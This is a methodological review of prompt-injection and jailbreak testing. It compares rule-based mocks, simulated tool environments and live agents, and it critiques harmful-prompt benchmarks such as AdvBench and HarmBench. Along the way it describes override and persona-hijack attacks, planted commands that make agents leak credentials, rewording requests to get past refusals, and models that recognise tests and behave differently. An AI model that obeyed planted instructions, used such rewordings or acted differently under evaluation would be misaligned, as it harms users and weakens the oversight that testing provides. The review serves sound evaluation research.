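Some of the rule-based mock's rates were old. One source was Perez and Ribeiro's 2022 work on GPT-3, a much older model than gpt-4o-mini.

Age does more damage because it affects some attacks more than others. Developers read the same papers as the people who build mocks, and they train their models against the attacks they find there. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI ranked the sources of a model's input, with the application's developer at the top, then the user, and text from tools and web pages at the bottom. It then had a language model write injections, placed them in search results, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as it would have without them.

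The Decoder reported that GPT-4o mini supports this method, and BTW Media quoted OpenAI's Olivier Godement agreeing that the method should stop the best-known override attack. Training is the most likely reason the live rate was 0% when the mock predicted 92%. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has run the same logs through a version of the model without the training.

The training didn't make the model safe in general. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison reports security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that the protection had little impact on common prompt injection approaches. The Watchtower results fit both accounts, since the override failed while persona hijacks and context manipulation often worked.

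Newer models show a similar unevenness. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, tested attacks in which planted text imitates the formatting and style of a user's message. Claude Opus 5 carried out a malicious task 29.7% of the time when the text was planted and 28.6% of the time when the user really asked, so the planted text worked about as well as a genuine request. In a small-scale experiment, a model they trained to resist imitations of style remained vulnerable to imitations of structure.

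A mock with stored rates will therefore tend to overstate how often famous attacks succeed, because developers train against them. It will have no rates for unpublished attacks. The problem may grow as training becomes more automated. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini against adversarial examples they generated during training, so a model may now learn to resist attacks that no paper has described.

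A single stored rate also can't be right for every model, because attack success varies widely between them. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, planted instructions in industrial documents that five models had to turn into compliance records. Override attacks succeeded in 0% of trials on a Claude Sonnet model and 30% on GPT-4o. The average across all five models was 47.7%, which implies a rate of about 70% on the three small open models. A mock that used this average would overstate the rate by about 48 points for the Claude Sonnet model and 18 points for GPT-4o.

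The remaining cause is that the effects of attack, defence and task don't combine in a simple way. There are too many combinations to find a published rate for each. An obvious shortcut is to store one rate per attack and multiply it by a fixed factor for each defence. The live results show why this fails:

- Structured prompting removed 78% of the persona hijack's success on classification, but only 10% of it on summaries.
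- Against persona hijacks on classification, structured prompting alone did better than structured prompting plus the fixed menu (15% against 33%). Against context manipulation on summaries, the menu did far better (38% against 75%).

No set of fixed factors can reproduce a reversal like the one in the second point. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a narrow choice of outputs made the forged authority more decisive, because none of the outputs allowed for uncertainty about the claim. They didn't test this explanation. Only a live test could have produced the result, because nobody writing the rules for a mock would have expected an extra layer of defence to double an attack's success.

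The effect of instructions also depends on which model receives them. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) had eight live models investigate faults using cloud logs that contained planted commands. When the models had permission to fix things, the share of trials in which they issued the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. When they were told only to report, Llama's rate fell by a factor of about three, to 30%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by a factor of 28, from 53.8% to 1.9%. The results also depended on how obvious the attack was. GPT-4o resisted one crude injection in all five trials and obeyed a disguised one in all five.

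### Exact repetition

The mock returns 92% for the undefended override on every run, with the same 92-point error each time. The zero spread between runs therefore shows only that the program is stable, whereas in most sciences it would be a sign of a good instrument.

Running the mock on more log entries would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the 92-point error. With 120 entries, the usual 95% margin around 92% is about 5 points either way; with 12,000, it would be half a point. A reader who took the narrower interval at face value would be more certain of the wrong figure. The interval measures how closely the sample follows the stored rate, and checking whether that rate is right requires testing a live model.

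Live models vary a little even at temperature 0, as Larsen found. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a similar result from a rerun of 700 prompts, in which 6.3% of the answers changed. This noise is trivial compared with the mock's errors.

### Another simulator and two live models

Pandey and Bhujang write that calibrated simulators of injection behaviour are common in safety work. Published checks of such simulators against live models seem to be very rare. The only other known check is in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026). They simulated an assistant that reads email, files and web pages and can then take actions, and later replaced the simulated model with real ones.

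Their simulator uses a formula rather than a list of rates. If p is the probability that the model obeys a planted instruction, then (leaving aside an adjustment for each task)

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + b·s − δ

where s is the strength of the attack, a and b set the model's general susceptibility, and δ is the protection from a defence. A warning in the prompt had an assumed δ of 1.5. The formula implies that obedience rises steadily with attack strength, and that a given defence always has the same effect.

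Neither assumption held for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model. At six supposedly increasing attack strengths, it obeyed 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of the time. The levels turned out to be different kinds of attack rather than degrees of one kind. The warning had no detectable effect either. Against an attack that works half the time, a δ of 1.5 should reduce success to 18%, but the measured rate was 46%. Each measured rate comes from only 24 samples and could be off by about 20 points, but success clearly did not rise steadily with attack strength.

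Aljumaily and colleagues ran their full set of 13 tasks with this model and a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, with 156 attack attempts per defence. The warning cut obedience from 67% to 65% on the small model and from 86% to 55% on the larger one. In the formula, these changes correspond to δ values of about 0.1 and 1.6, respectively. The assumed value was nearly right for one model and far off for the other, and finding out which required running both.

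The simulator also predicted that a persistent attacker would eventually get past every defence that relied on the model's own judgement. That was roughly right for the warning, with attack success rates of 91% and 85% after ten attempts. It looked wrong for a stronger combination that marked untrusted text and had the model screen it for attacks, where the rates after the same number of attempts were 38% on the small model and 0% on the larger one. However, the two tests weren't quite comparable, because the simulated attacker adapted and made up to 25 attempts, while the live attacks were fixed.

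The simulation accurately forecast the performance of the monitors, ordinary programs that Aljumaily and colleagues built to inspect each action the model proposes and block any that the user's task doesn't call for. It predicted that only one of the 13 tasks would let an attack past the strictest monitor. In the live runs, 2 of 156 attacks got through with the small model and 12 of 156 with the larger one, all in that task. Some of this accuracy was to be expected, because the monitor's rules largely match the definition of an unauthorised action used in scoring. The prediction also held because the simulator ran the actual monitor code, which is deterministic. The simulation's errors came from the part that imitated a language model.

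### Cheap tests on the real model

Cost is the usual argument for a mock, but it is a weak one for small models. The Watchtower experiment needed 9,600 answers from gpt-4o-mini. If each query were 500 tokens long, the input would have cost about 72 cents at the launch price of 15 cents per million input tokens, which is too little to justify avoiding the live model.

Serious attack campaigns take a lot of computing time, however. In an earlier study, *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (February 2025), Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues looked for a way to reduce that time while still testing the real model. They used six jailbreak methods that together produced 727 attack prompts for each harmful request, and ran them on 300 requests and 33 small open models, for more than seven million attempts. A model failed on a request if any of the 727 prompts worked. Each request took 1,731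 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

Three much faster tests were then run on the same models to try to predict the results. Direct prompting sends the harmful request unchanged and takes one answer. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few words of agreement and lets the model continue. Both take about a second per request. An embedding-space attack takes about five seconds and requires access to the model's internals, because it directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input.

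Across model families, direct prompting ranked the models most like the full set of attacks did, with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for embedding-space attacks and 0.79 for prefilling. But its success rate was nearly always under 5%, even for models that the full set broke much more often, so it was a poor guide to the full set's success rate. Embedding-space attacks predicted that rate better, with a linear correlation of 0.87 (r² = 0.76, compared with 0.05 to 0.22 for the Watchtower mock).

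Beyer and colleagues compared how weak different models are, while Pandey and Bhujang compared how well different attacks work on one model, which a single request sent without any jailbreak can't show. Many of the 33 models Beyer and colleagues tested were variants of the same few originals, so the study had fewer than 33 independent cases. With fewer than about 50 requests, direct prompting often recorded 0% compliance for models that do sometimes comply, and the ranking became erratic. Beyer and colleagues expected the number of requests needed to rise as models improved, and they didn't test models of the size that companies now deploy.

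Still, the low-compute tests had an advantage that a mock cannot have, because they ran on the same network as the heavy attack. When a developer trains a model to refuse more, the direct success rate can change along with the rate under heavy attack. Beyer and colleagues checked this by giving one Llama model between 1 and 300 steps of safety training. The low-compute results generally followed the heavy-attack result as training progressed.

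### What mocks are good for

A rule-based simulator is useful for checking that the benchmark itself works. A tester can confirm that the scoring code registers a successful attack, and can also set the simulator's attack success rate to 25% and see whether the final report shows about 25%. If it doesn't, the run's log might have missing entries, or a defence might have been switched on in the wrong condition.

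Aljumaily and colleagues used a fake model in a more demanding way. They gave it known values of a, b and δ, then checked whether their measuring program could recover them. The program estimated δ as 1.49, when the true value was 1.5. The 95% intervals for all three parameters contained the true values, though the interval for b only just did. This established that the program could measure a model that followed the formula. When they ran it on the real model, they found that the model didn't follow the formula.

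A mock used like this should fail in the ways live models do. When Aljumaily and colleagues measured their smallest model, only 58% and 50% of its replies to the two supposedly strongest attacks were in a format their software could read. They warn that the low success rates for those attacks shouldn't count as resistance. A mock that always replies in the correct format would not have exposed this problem, so it is worth programming one to also return empty, garbled and half-finished answers.

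Mocks can also help testers form hypotheses, which is how Pandey and Bhujang recommend using them. To write a mock, its author must state, before seeing live data, which attacks should work and how much each defence should help. A wrong prediction does little harm and may be informative. For example, direct overrides were expected to succeed 92% of the time, so the observed rate of 0% showed how models had changed. But a tester who sends only the mock's most promising attacks to the live model will miss results that nobody expected, such as persona hijacks succeeding more often on classification because of its fixed menu.

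## Live models in simulated surroundings

A language model that can call tools, such as a mailbox or a payment service, is usually called an agent. Most tests of agents query the real model and simulate everything around it. This avoids the errors of a mock model, because the response to a planted instruction is genuine. But whether an attack succeeds also depends on the tools. A model may follow an instruction to send out a password, and the company's network may then block the message. If the simulation has no such block, the test will record a success for an attack that would have failed on the real network.

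### Scripted, invented and working tools

A scripted tool returns text prepared in advance, such as a fixed set of emails when the agent asks for new ones. The tester plants an instruction in that text and checks whether the agent carries it out. AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark from 2024, has 97 ordinary user tasks and 629 attack cases in four simulated applications. In AgentHarm, the attack is the user's own request for a harmful job that takes several steps. Chen and colleagues, who built a rival platform and so aren't neutral, criticise both benchmarks for using static tools with hardcoded outputs.

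Scripts give every model the same text, which makes comparisons easy, though researchers have also run adaptive attacks within AgentDojo. But a script's author has to foresee what the agent will do. If the agent looks up a sender before replying and nobody wrote a result for that lookup, the scenario fails.

ToolEmu, also from 2024, avoids this problem by having a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent issues a call, the second model writes what such a tool might plausibly return. Testers don't have to program the tools, so they can cover many of them. However, there is no real file system, so a file that the agent deleted could reappear two steps later.

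An invented environment can also be too lenient. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) reports results on the same 150 web tasks in a model-generated environment and in a real browser. For the untrained agent, 51.8% of attempts appeared to succeed only in the generated environment, and 23.1% succeeded in both. After three rounds of training, the figures were 36.4% and 42.9%. The results differed between environments partly because the browser rejected malformed actions that the generated environment had accepted. The untrained agent produced at least one malformed action in 132 of 450 attempts. Still, the improvement from training carried over to the browser. These were ordinary tasks rather than attacks, but a lenient environment would presumably accept malformed attacks too.

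The third design is the resettable working copy, which Chen and colleagues used for their DecodingTrust-Agent Platform of May 2026. The tester plants the attack, for example in an email or a tool's description, before giving the agent its task. An attack can build up over several steps, so two planted requests might each look harmless but together move money to the attacker. Some agents tested in these copies carried out a harmful action and then refused.

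Chen and colleagues matched the names, descriptions, inputs and output formats of the official tools one to one, and write that this will ensure "faithful transferability" of results to real systems. This claim rests on resemblance. Their main experiments instead measured how well attacks transferred between agents inside the simulated platform. They developed each attack against one agent running GPT-5.1, with up to ten rounds of revision, and kept the attacks that worked. They then replayed these unchanged on eight other combinations of model and agent software. Attacks planted by a third party succeeded 17.7% to 55.7% of the time.

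Attacks made for one agent often work on others, but this does not show whether an attack that works on the copy of Gmail would work equally often on Gmail. Finding out would require running the same attacks on test accounts at the real service. Matching the interface is a sensible start, since it is most of what the agent encounters. But a real mail service also filters spam, and a copy without the same filter would deliver emails that might never reach the agent on the real service.

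The software that connects the model to its tools also affects how often attacks succeed. With GPT-5.2 as the model, attacks by a malicious user succeeded 58.8% of the time in OpenAI's agent software and 38.6% in OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent. A test that runs the right model in the wrong software could therefore misstate the success rate by about 20 percentage points, even if the simulated mailbox is realistic.

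*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another prompt-injection benchmark, makes the opposite claim about its own attacks. Each was written for the tools and records of one simulated environment, so it would not transfer to a real deployment without a redesign. This claim is meant to reassure readers worried about misuse, and it concerns the attack texts rather than the success rates. But it also makes the rates hard to check, because nobody can rerun the attacks unchanged on a live system.

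### Where the gap opens

Robotics researchers have long trained machines in simulators and measured how much worse they perform outside. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose using the same framework for language-model agents. They define the gap as

G = (score in simulation) − (score in the real environment)

with the same scoring in both places. If the score is an attack success rate, a positive gap means that the simulation exaggerates the danger and a negative gap means that it understates it. Liu and colleagues trace the gap to four parts of the agent's situation. The last column below applies their scheme to attacks.

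| Part | What tends to differ in real use | How it could distort an attack test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Typos, other languages, irrelevant clutter | Planted text may stand out more in a tidy inbox |
| Actions | Many similar or overlapping tools | The simulator may accept a call that the real service would reject |
| Transitions | Timeouts, partial failures | The simulator may lack the file or permission that decides the outcome |
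| Rewards | Costs and delays as well as correct answers | The judge may count a payment that a bank would have stopped |

Liu and colleagues cite tests in which agents received the same kinds of instruction in different languages. Error rates rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The agents often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in the user's language, which the tool couldn't process. These were ordinary mistakes, but they also affect attack tests, because an agent that makes mistakes in its tool calls will also make them when following an attacker's instructions. Chen and colleagues saw this with GPT-OSS-120B, which completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks. It went along with most attacks but often failed to finish them, so the 28.5% success rate of third-party attacks makes it look more secure than it is.

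The framework shows where to look for a gap but not how large it will be. Some figures come from cyber-security simulators, where researchers train small network agents by trial and error. These agents are not language models, so the evidence applies to language models only loosely. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained an attacking agent in one simulator, CyberWheel, and ran it without retraining in another, NetSecGame, after translating NetSecGame's observations and actions into terms the agent could use. The agent won 99.1% of episodes in CyberWheel and 47.4% in NetSecGame.

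Saika and colleagues then added a learned step to make the two simulators' observations look more alike. The gap shrank from 51.7 points to 15.3 because the agent's win rate in the first simulator fell to 60.5%. Its win rate in the second also fell slightly, to 45.2%. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is good, and anyone reporting a gap should give both win rates.

Agents trained in a simulator can also learn its quirks. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, warns that such an agent may do very well in the simulator but behave unpredictably on a real network. A language model has less opportunity to learn these quirks if it was not trained in the test environment. The risk is greater for an automated attacker that revises its attacks inside a simulator, because any quirk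 that lets an attack through will count as progress.

### The same attacks on simulated and live systems

The most direct comparison for language-model agents comes from software development. Many projects use an agent to review code that outsiders submit, and it runs automatically on a hosting service such as GitHub. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) created temporary GitHub projects, planted attacks in the submissions, and let GitHub itself run the real agent. They put the same 69 attack channels through AgentDojo, ToolEmu and InjecAgent, another benchmark with simulated tools.

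On the live service, 14 channels worked and 55 failed.

| | Real successes predicted | Real failures wrongly predicted to succeed | Agreement with the live result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The two benchmarks with the higher agreement detected none of the attacks that worked. Predicting that every attack will fail gives 79.7% agreement, because 55 of the 69 attacks failed. AgentDojo's verdicts were only slightly informative. It labelled 71% of the successful attacks and 85% of the unsuccessful ones as failures, so a "failed" verdict divides the odds that an attack works by only about 1.2.

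Most of the misses had little to do with the model. In one case the planted text contained an instruction to read out a credential that GitHub stores on the machine running the review. The model followed the instruction in the simulation too, but the simulated machine had no stored credential, so the tool returned nothing and the benchmark recorded a failed attack. The false alarms occurred because the real service isolates programs and restricts network access, and the simulation didn't. Both are what Liu and colleagues call transition gaps. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their 11 main attack scenarios on GitHub five times, and each scenario had the same outcome every time. This suggests that the infrastructure affected the results more than random variation in the model's wording did.

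Isbarov and colleagues deliberately included attacks that exploit the state of the live machine and attacks that its restrictions block, so their 71% miss rate isn't an estimate for simulated tests in general. They also point out that the three benchmarks were not designed for this setting, and that a simulator with the missing machine state would do better. Their experiment shows that a live model and a faithful-looking tool are not enough if the simulation leaves out the detail on which the attack depends. Testers can't add a detail they don't know about, and Isbarov and colleagues found the stored credential only by running attacks on the real service, after three simpler attempts had failed there.

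*QueryIPI* (2025) describes attacks developed on simulated versions of five coding assistants and then tried on the real products. They worked 50.4% of the time on average, less often than in simulation. The paper attributes the drop to the companies' undisclosed defences and to the simulation itself, but the test can't separate the two. A rival method averaged 2% on the real products, but it had to run without its more effective route of attack, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about whether simulation ranks methods correctly.

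### Software that a model plays and software it writes

ToolEmu assumes that a language model can stand in for a program. *When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang et al., October 2026) tested a version of this assumption with 15 models. Each model first played the role of a piece of network software in a conversation, answering messages as the software would, and then wrote the same software as a real program. Li and colleagues attacked both versions with the same messages and used the same automatic rule to decide whether each attack worked.

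To make sure the attacks were fair, they also wrote a secure program for each kind of software and confirmed that it blocked every attack. Then they switched off one security check at a time and confirmed that the matching attack got through. This positive control makes it possible to trace a failure by a model's program to a particular missing check.

Once the models had the full security requirements, the median attack success rate for three of the four kinds of software was 4% or less in both forms, which left little to compare. For the fourth, DNS software, which turns website names into network addresses, the median was 13% for the simulated software and 15% for the written programs. The absolute difference between the two forms averaged 5.4 percentage points per model.

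To find out whether the same weaknesses appeared in both forms, Li and colleagues compared 115 pairs of a model and an attack, taking the majority result of up to three runs:

| | Program vulnerable | Program safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation vulnerable | 14 | 4 |
| Simulation safe | 3 | 94 |

The two forms disagreed on 7 of the 115 pairs, or 6%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.76. The same calculation on the GitHub figures gives about 0.15 for AgentDojo. A "safe" verdict from the simulation cuts the odds that the program is vulnerable to about a fifth. This is much better than any result in the GitHub comparison, probably because the conversation contained all the information that decided the outcome.

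The simulation is still a rough filter. It missed 3 of 17 vulnerable pairs, and with so few cases the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 94%. Li and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison on five security checks, in which one successful attack in any run counted as a vulnerability. The simulation caught only 16 of 26 vulnerabilities in that comparison.

The errors went in both directions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was vulnerable to 42% of attacks when it played the DNS software, while the program it wrote was vulnerable to 15%, though with so few runs the difference could be chance. In conversation, the model would note the identification number that a genuine reply must carry and then accept a forged reply with the wrong number. Its program checked the number every time because the rule was in the code. The opposite happened with a limit on how long the software may store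 an answer. All but one of the 15 models respected the limit in conversation, but seven wrote programs that omitted it, which an attacker could exploit.

Simulating attacks in conversation cost more than attacking programs the model had written, but took about half as long. Testing a model on one kind of software cost a median of $3.00 by simulation and $1.65 by having it write three programs and attacking those. Simulation cost more because the model has to take part in every simulated attack but writes each program only once.

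These results are probably a favourable case for ToolEmu's approach, because each model was imitating software that it would itself write, from a full specification. A model that simulates a commercial payment service has to imitate code it has never had access to.

### When live testing would do harm

Although live systems may expose what simulations omit, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAFESEARCH* why they didn't use them to test what an agent does when a web search returns an unreliable page. A live test would mean pushing a bad page up a public search engine's rankings, where ordinary people would also find it. They also cite cost and side effects. The search company controls the ranking algorithm, so testers couldn't guarantee that the page would appear when the agent searched or disappear afterwards.

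The test simulates as little as possible. The agent runs a real search and receives the real results, plus one page that a language model wrote for the test. Across 300 cases and 17 models, the highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1 mini in a setup where the model just receives the search results for the user's question.

That figure assumes that the bad page has already reached the agent, so it doesn't measure how often users would come to harm. Dong and colleagues also discarded any case in which a baseline agent couldn't be misled. This is a reasonable check that the attack is possible, but it raises the rates. To learn about exposure, they looked at unmanipulated searches, where about 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results came from content farms or similar sites. Switching on search changed an agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions. Such observation harms nobody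 and uses entirely real surroundings, but it can't show what a determined attacker would achieve.

The argument from harm is strong for public search engines but much weaker where the tester can own everything the attack touches. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a real server with working Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. They tried 169 attacks with each of five models, and between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on the model. Every attack through a group chat worked. Real emails were delivered and real money could move, but only between accounts that belonged to the experiment. Isbarov and colleagues did much the same with temporary GitHub projects.

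Zhao and colleagues didn't also run their attacks in a simulator, so their rates don't measure the simulation gap. They do show that "too dangerous to test live" has to be argued case by case. The claim holds for search rankings, and it would be hard to dispute for hospital records or a working power grid. For email, chat and code review, a tester can usually set up accounts and limit the damage, though this takes some labour. A sensible compromise would be to run all the attacks in a simulator and a sample of them on live test accounts, including attacks that failed in the simulator as well as those that succeeded. In the GitHub comparison, following up only the attacks that AgentDojo rated successful would have missed 10 of the 14 that worked.

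### Models that recognise a test

The comparison so far has held the model fixed and changed only its surroundings, but a model may respond to signs that its surroundings are artificial. This is called evaluation awareness, and it is a problem for measurement even if the model does not intend to deceive. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of benchmarks, and developers train them on artificial tasks, so a model can learn to behave differently in situations that look like tests.

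Crude simulations contain many clues that the model is being tested. An inbox might hold only four emails, one of them an obvious trap. A sent message might never appear in the outbox, or a company might have a name that only a test author would choose. Any of these could make the model more careful, and the test would then understate the danger. The test could also overstate it, since a model that treats the money in a scenario as imaginary has less reason to refuse to move it.

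Comparisons between models can be distorted when one recognises simulations more often than another. Suppose that an attack works on each of two models 30% of the time when the model treats the situation as real, and 5% of the time when it treats it as a test. If the first model recognises the simulation in 20% of trials, the attack's measured success rate will be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. If the second recognises it in 80%, the measured rate will be 10%. The second model looks much safer, although the two are equally vulnerable in real use.

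A tester can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior by keeping the attack and the task the same and removing clues to the test one at a time. If the attack's success rate changes when an ordinary company name replaces a placeholder, recognition is a likely explanation. Telling the model that it is being tested, or that it isn't, gives another estimate of the effect, although the statement may affect the model in other ways. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are evidence of recognition, but their absence doesn't rule it out, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

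Live surroundings give a model fewer clues that the scenario is a test, but they don't remove them all. A mailbox opened last week for an experiment has little history, and a GitHub project created minutes before the attack has none. Dong and colleagues' design may give fewer clues than some live tests, because all but one of its search results are authentic.

Recognition also makes progress harder to track. A model may recognize a simulation as a test when its predecessor did not, so part of any drop in attack success between the two could come from that recognition.

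## What curated and sanitised prompt sets contain

Even testers who query a live model in realistic surroundings may use requests that someone else wrote years earlier. Two public lists are especially common. AdvBench, published in 2023 in a paper on an automated attack, has 520 requests for harmful help. HarmBench, published in 2024 as part of a framework for comparing automated attacks, has 400. Later lists often borrow from these two. For example, 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 requests come from AdvBench. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers citing AdvBench, HarmBench or their main derivatives.

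Benchmark builders have no standard way of making a prompt set. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), some write the requests by hand, some have a language model expand a few examples, and some filter and rebalance older sets.

Most entries in AdvBench and HarmBench are undisguised requests. A researcher can send them to a model unchanged, which tests whether the model refuses when someone asks openly for something harmful, or treat each entry as a goal and use an attack method to find a way to reach it. HarmBench was designed for use with attack methods, so it is a little unfair to criticise its entries for being poor attacks. However, many published success rates come from sending the entries unchanged.

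### Near-copies

Golchin and Wetter checked how much the requests in each list repeat each other. They used a small language model to convert each request into numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity of every pair, with 1 meaning identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's requests had at least one near-copy at a similarity of 0.95, and more than 11% had one at 0.99.

For comparison, they ran the same check on equally large samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This table gives the share of items with no match at a looser threshold of 0.85:

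| | Safety list | Mathematics sample of the same size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | about 11% | nearly 94% |
| HarmBench | 84% | 96.5% |

The comparison with mathematics is less informative than it looks because the similarity measure can miss repetition in GSM8K. Two word problems can require the same calculation but have low similarity because they involve different people and objects. Short requests for help with a crime tend to share an opening and a sentence structure, which makes them more similar by this measure. GSM8K may therefore be more repetitive than its score suggests. The AdvBench figures are still striking on their own, and Golchin and Wetter give examples of several entries that ask for the same thing in slightly different words.

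HarmBench contains much less duplication than AdvBench. When Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.90, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, while all 200 of the HarmBench requests they used remained.

Losing 313 requests considerably weakens what a clean result on AdvBench can show. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to 1.4%, and a model with a harm rate of 1% would pass about 12% of the time instead of 0.5%. (This assumes that near-copies add no information, which is slightly too harsh, and that the remaining 207 are independent, which is probably too generous.)

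### Alarming words

Golchin and Wetter also object to the wording of the prompts. They argue that real attackers conceal their aims, whereas the aim is explicit in these prompts. Frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench include "without getting caught" and demands for step-by-step instructions. They support the claim about real attackers with general works on security rather than a sample of attacks, and some careless people surely do make blunt requests. But their argument leads to a testable prediction that, if models mainly react to alarming words, they should comply more often when those words are removed and the aim stays the same.

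They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests in this way and sent both versions to ten models. The mean attack success rates were:

| List | Requests used | Original wording | Alarming wording removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

After rewriting, every model had a success rate of at least 70% on every list. An answer to a rewritten request counted as a success only if it was both unsafe and practical, while an answer to an original request only had to be unsafe. This stricter scoring biases the comparison against Golchin and Wetter's conclusion.

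The published figures give little evidence that the original lists rank models in the same order as the rewritten ones. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between success rates before and after rewriting is 0.20 on AdvBench, −0.11 on HarmBench and 0.42 on StrongREJECT, all below the threshold of about 0.65 for statistical significance with ten models. On HarmBench, GPT-4o tied for the lowest success rate on the original requests, at 0.5%, and had the highest on the rewritten ones, at 89%.

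The correlations are weak partly because the original rates are too low to separate the models. Seven of the ten complied with five or fewer of the 207 AdvBench requests, so changing a couple of answers could reorder them. The rates after rewriting are also close together, so chance can affect the ranking more. Beyer and colleagues found that direct requests ranked models well, but they were predicting the combined result of many attacks on small open models. How well a plain list of requests ranks models may depend on which attack it is meant to predict.

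### How much the rewriting shows

The result would mean little if the rewritten requests no longer asked for the same harm. To guard against this, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-4o state the harmful aim of each original request. The judge then scored the answer against that statement and marked it as safer if it served a different aim. This is a sensible precaution, but language models carried out every step, and the judge accepted answers that a person would have to adjust before using. Golchin and Wetter did not measure whether the answers would help a real offender as much as answers to the original requests would. The difference could be small for propaganda and large for a technical task.

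The rewriting also changed how the requests were framed, and a change in framing can work as a jailbreak even if every alarming word stays. Golchin and Wetter present the same procedure as a jailbreak, and with several retries on the failures it reached 90% to 100% success. It is therefore hard to tell whether the models had been refusing because of the words or whether the rewriting was simply a good attack. The experiment did not test prompts that kept the new framing but restored the alarming words. If the models had refused those prompts, the words would have been responsible.

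The judge was GPT-5.1, the same model that had rewritten the requests. Three human experts rated a sample of 100 answers, and the judge matched their majority verdict on safety for 90% of the answers and on practicality for 94%. Pairs of experts agreed less often, on 82% for safety and 77% for practicality. These figures overstate the judge's reliability, because most of the answers were probably unsafe and practical, so a judge that gave every answer the same verdict could have scored nearly as well.

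Judge errors can't explain the whole result. About 96% of the recorded successes would have to be mistakes for the true rate on the rewritten AdvBench requests to be 3.86%. If the error rate is close to the one the experts found, most of the increase remains.

Both authors work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and stands to gain if customers decide that the free public lists are inadequate. That interest isn't a reason to discard the figures, but it makes an independent repeat more valuable. The paper includes the instructions and settings needed to run one.

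Golchin and Wetter have the least support for their broadest claim, that developers' private tests and safety training probably depend on the same alarming words. They suggest this because models that their developers considered reasonably safe failed on the rewritten requests. But any strong jailbreak would produce the same failures, whatever the private tests contain.

A low attack success rate on the original lists is good evidence that a model refuses blunt requests. This may be useful to operators worried about impulsive or unskilled users, but it is weak evidence of how the model responds to someone who takes a minute to rephrase.

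### Distance from what users ask

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Average similarity based on shared words was about 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. For similarity based on meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

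Some of this gap would appear for any list about a single subject. Cooking questions, for example, would resemble each other more than they would resemble a mixture of homework, code and small talk. The near-copies in AdvBench probably widen the gap.

Kaur's own caveat matters more. Ordinary queries are not attacks, and a list of attacks is supposed to differ from them. AdvBench could be far from everyday use and still be close to what attackers send. To find out, someone would have to compare it with a large sample of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no such sample that is public. (Researchers have published attacks that people wrote for organised exercises, but those people had been invited to attack.)

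On two measures of the distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from ordinary queries. Two good samples of the same population of attacks should be closer to each other than to ordinary queries. So at most one of them can closely resemble real attacks, unless real attacks are so varied that two good samples of this size would be this far apart.

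Neither list can therefore provide an overall harm rate for a deployed model. Most users are not attackers, so their queries need a separate sample, and the rate among attackers depends on a distribution that nobody has measured.

### Deleting requests and rewording them

The 2,100 questions counted earlier for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, are a sanitised subset. According to Kaur, its builders took the Chinese version, removed questions with highly sensitive keywords, and then cut each of the seven categories to 300 questions. They did this because commercial providers filter what reaches their models and limit how many queries a customer can send.

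These reasons are understandable, but keywords determined which questions were removed, so the remaining ones are not a random sample of the original test. Also, if a provider's filter would block a question in real use, the filter is part of what protects the public. Deleting the question leaves a test of the model on whatever its filter lets through, which may be reasonable to measure but is not the same as the safety of the product.

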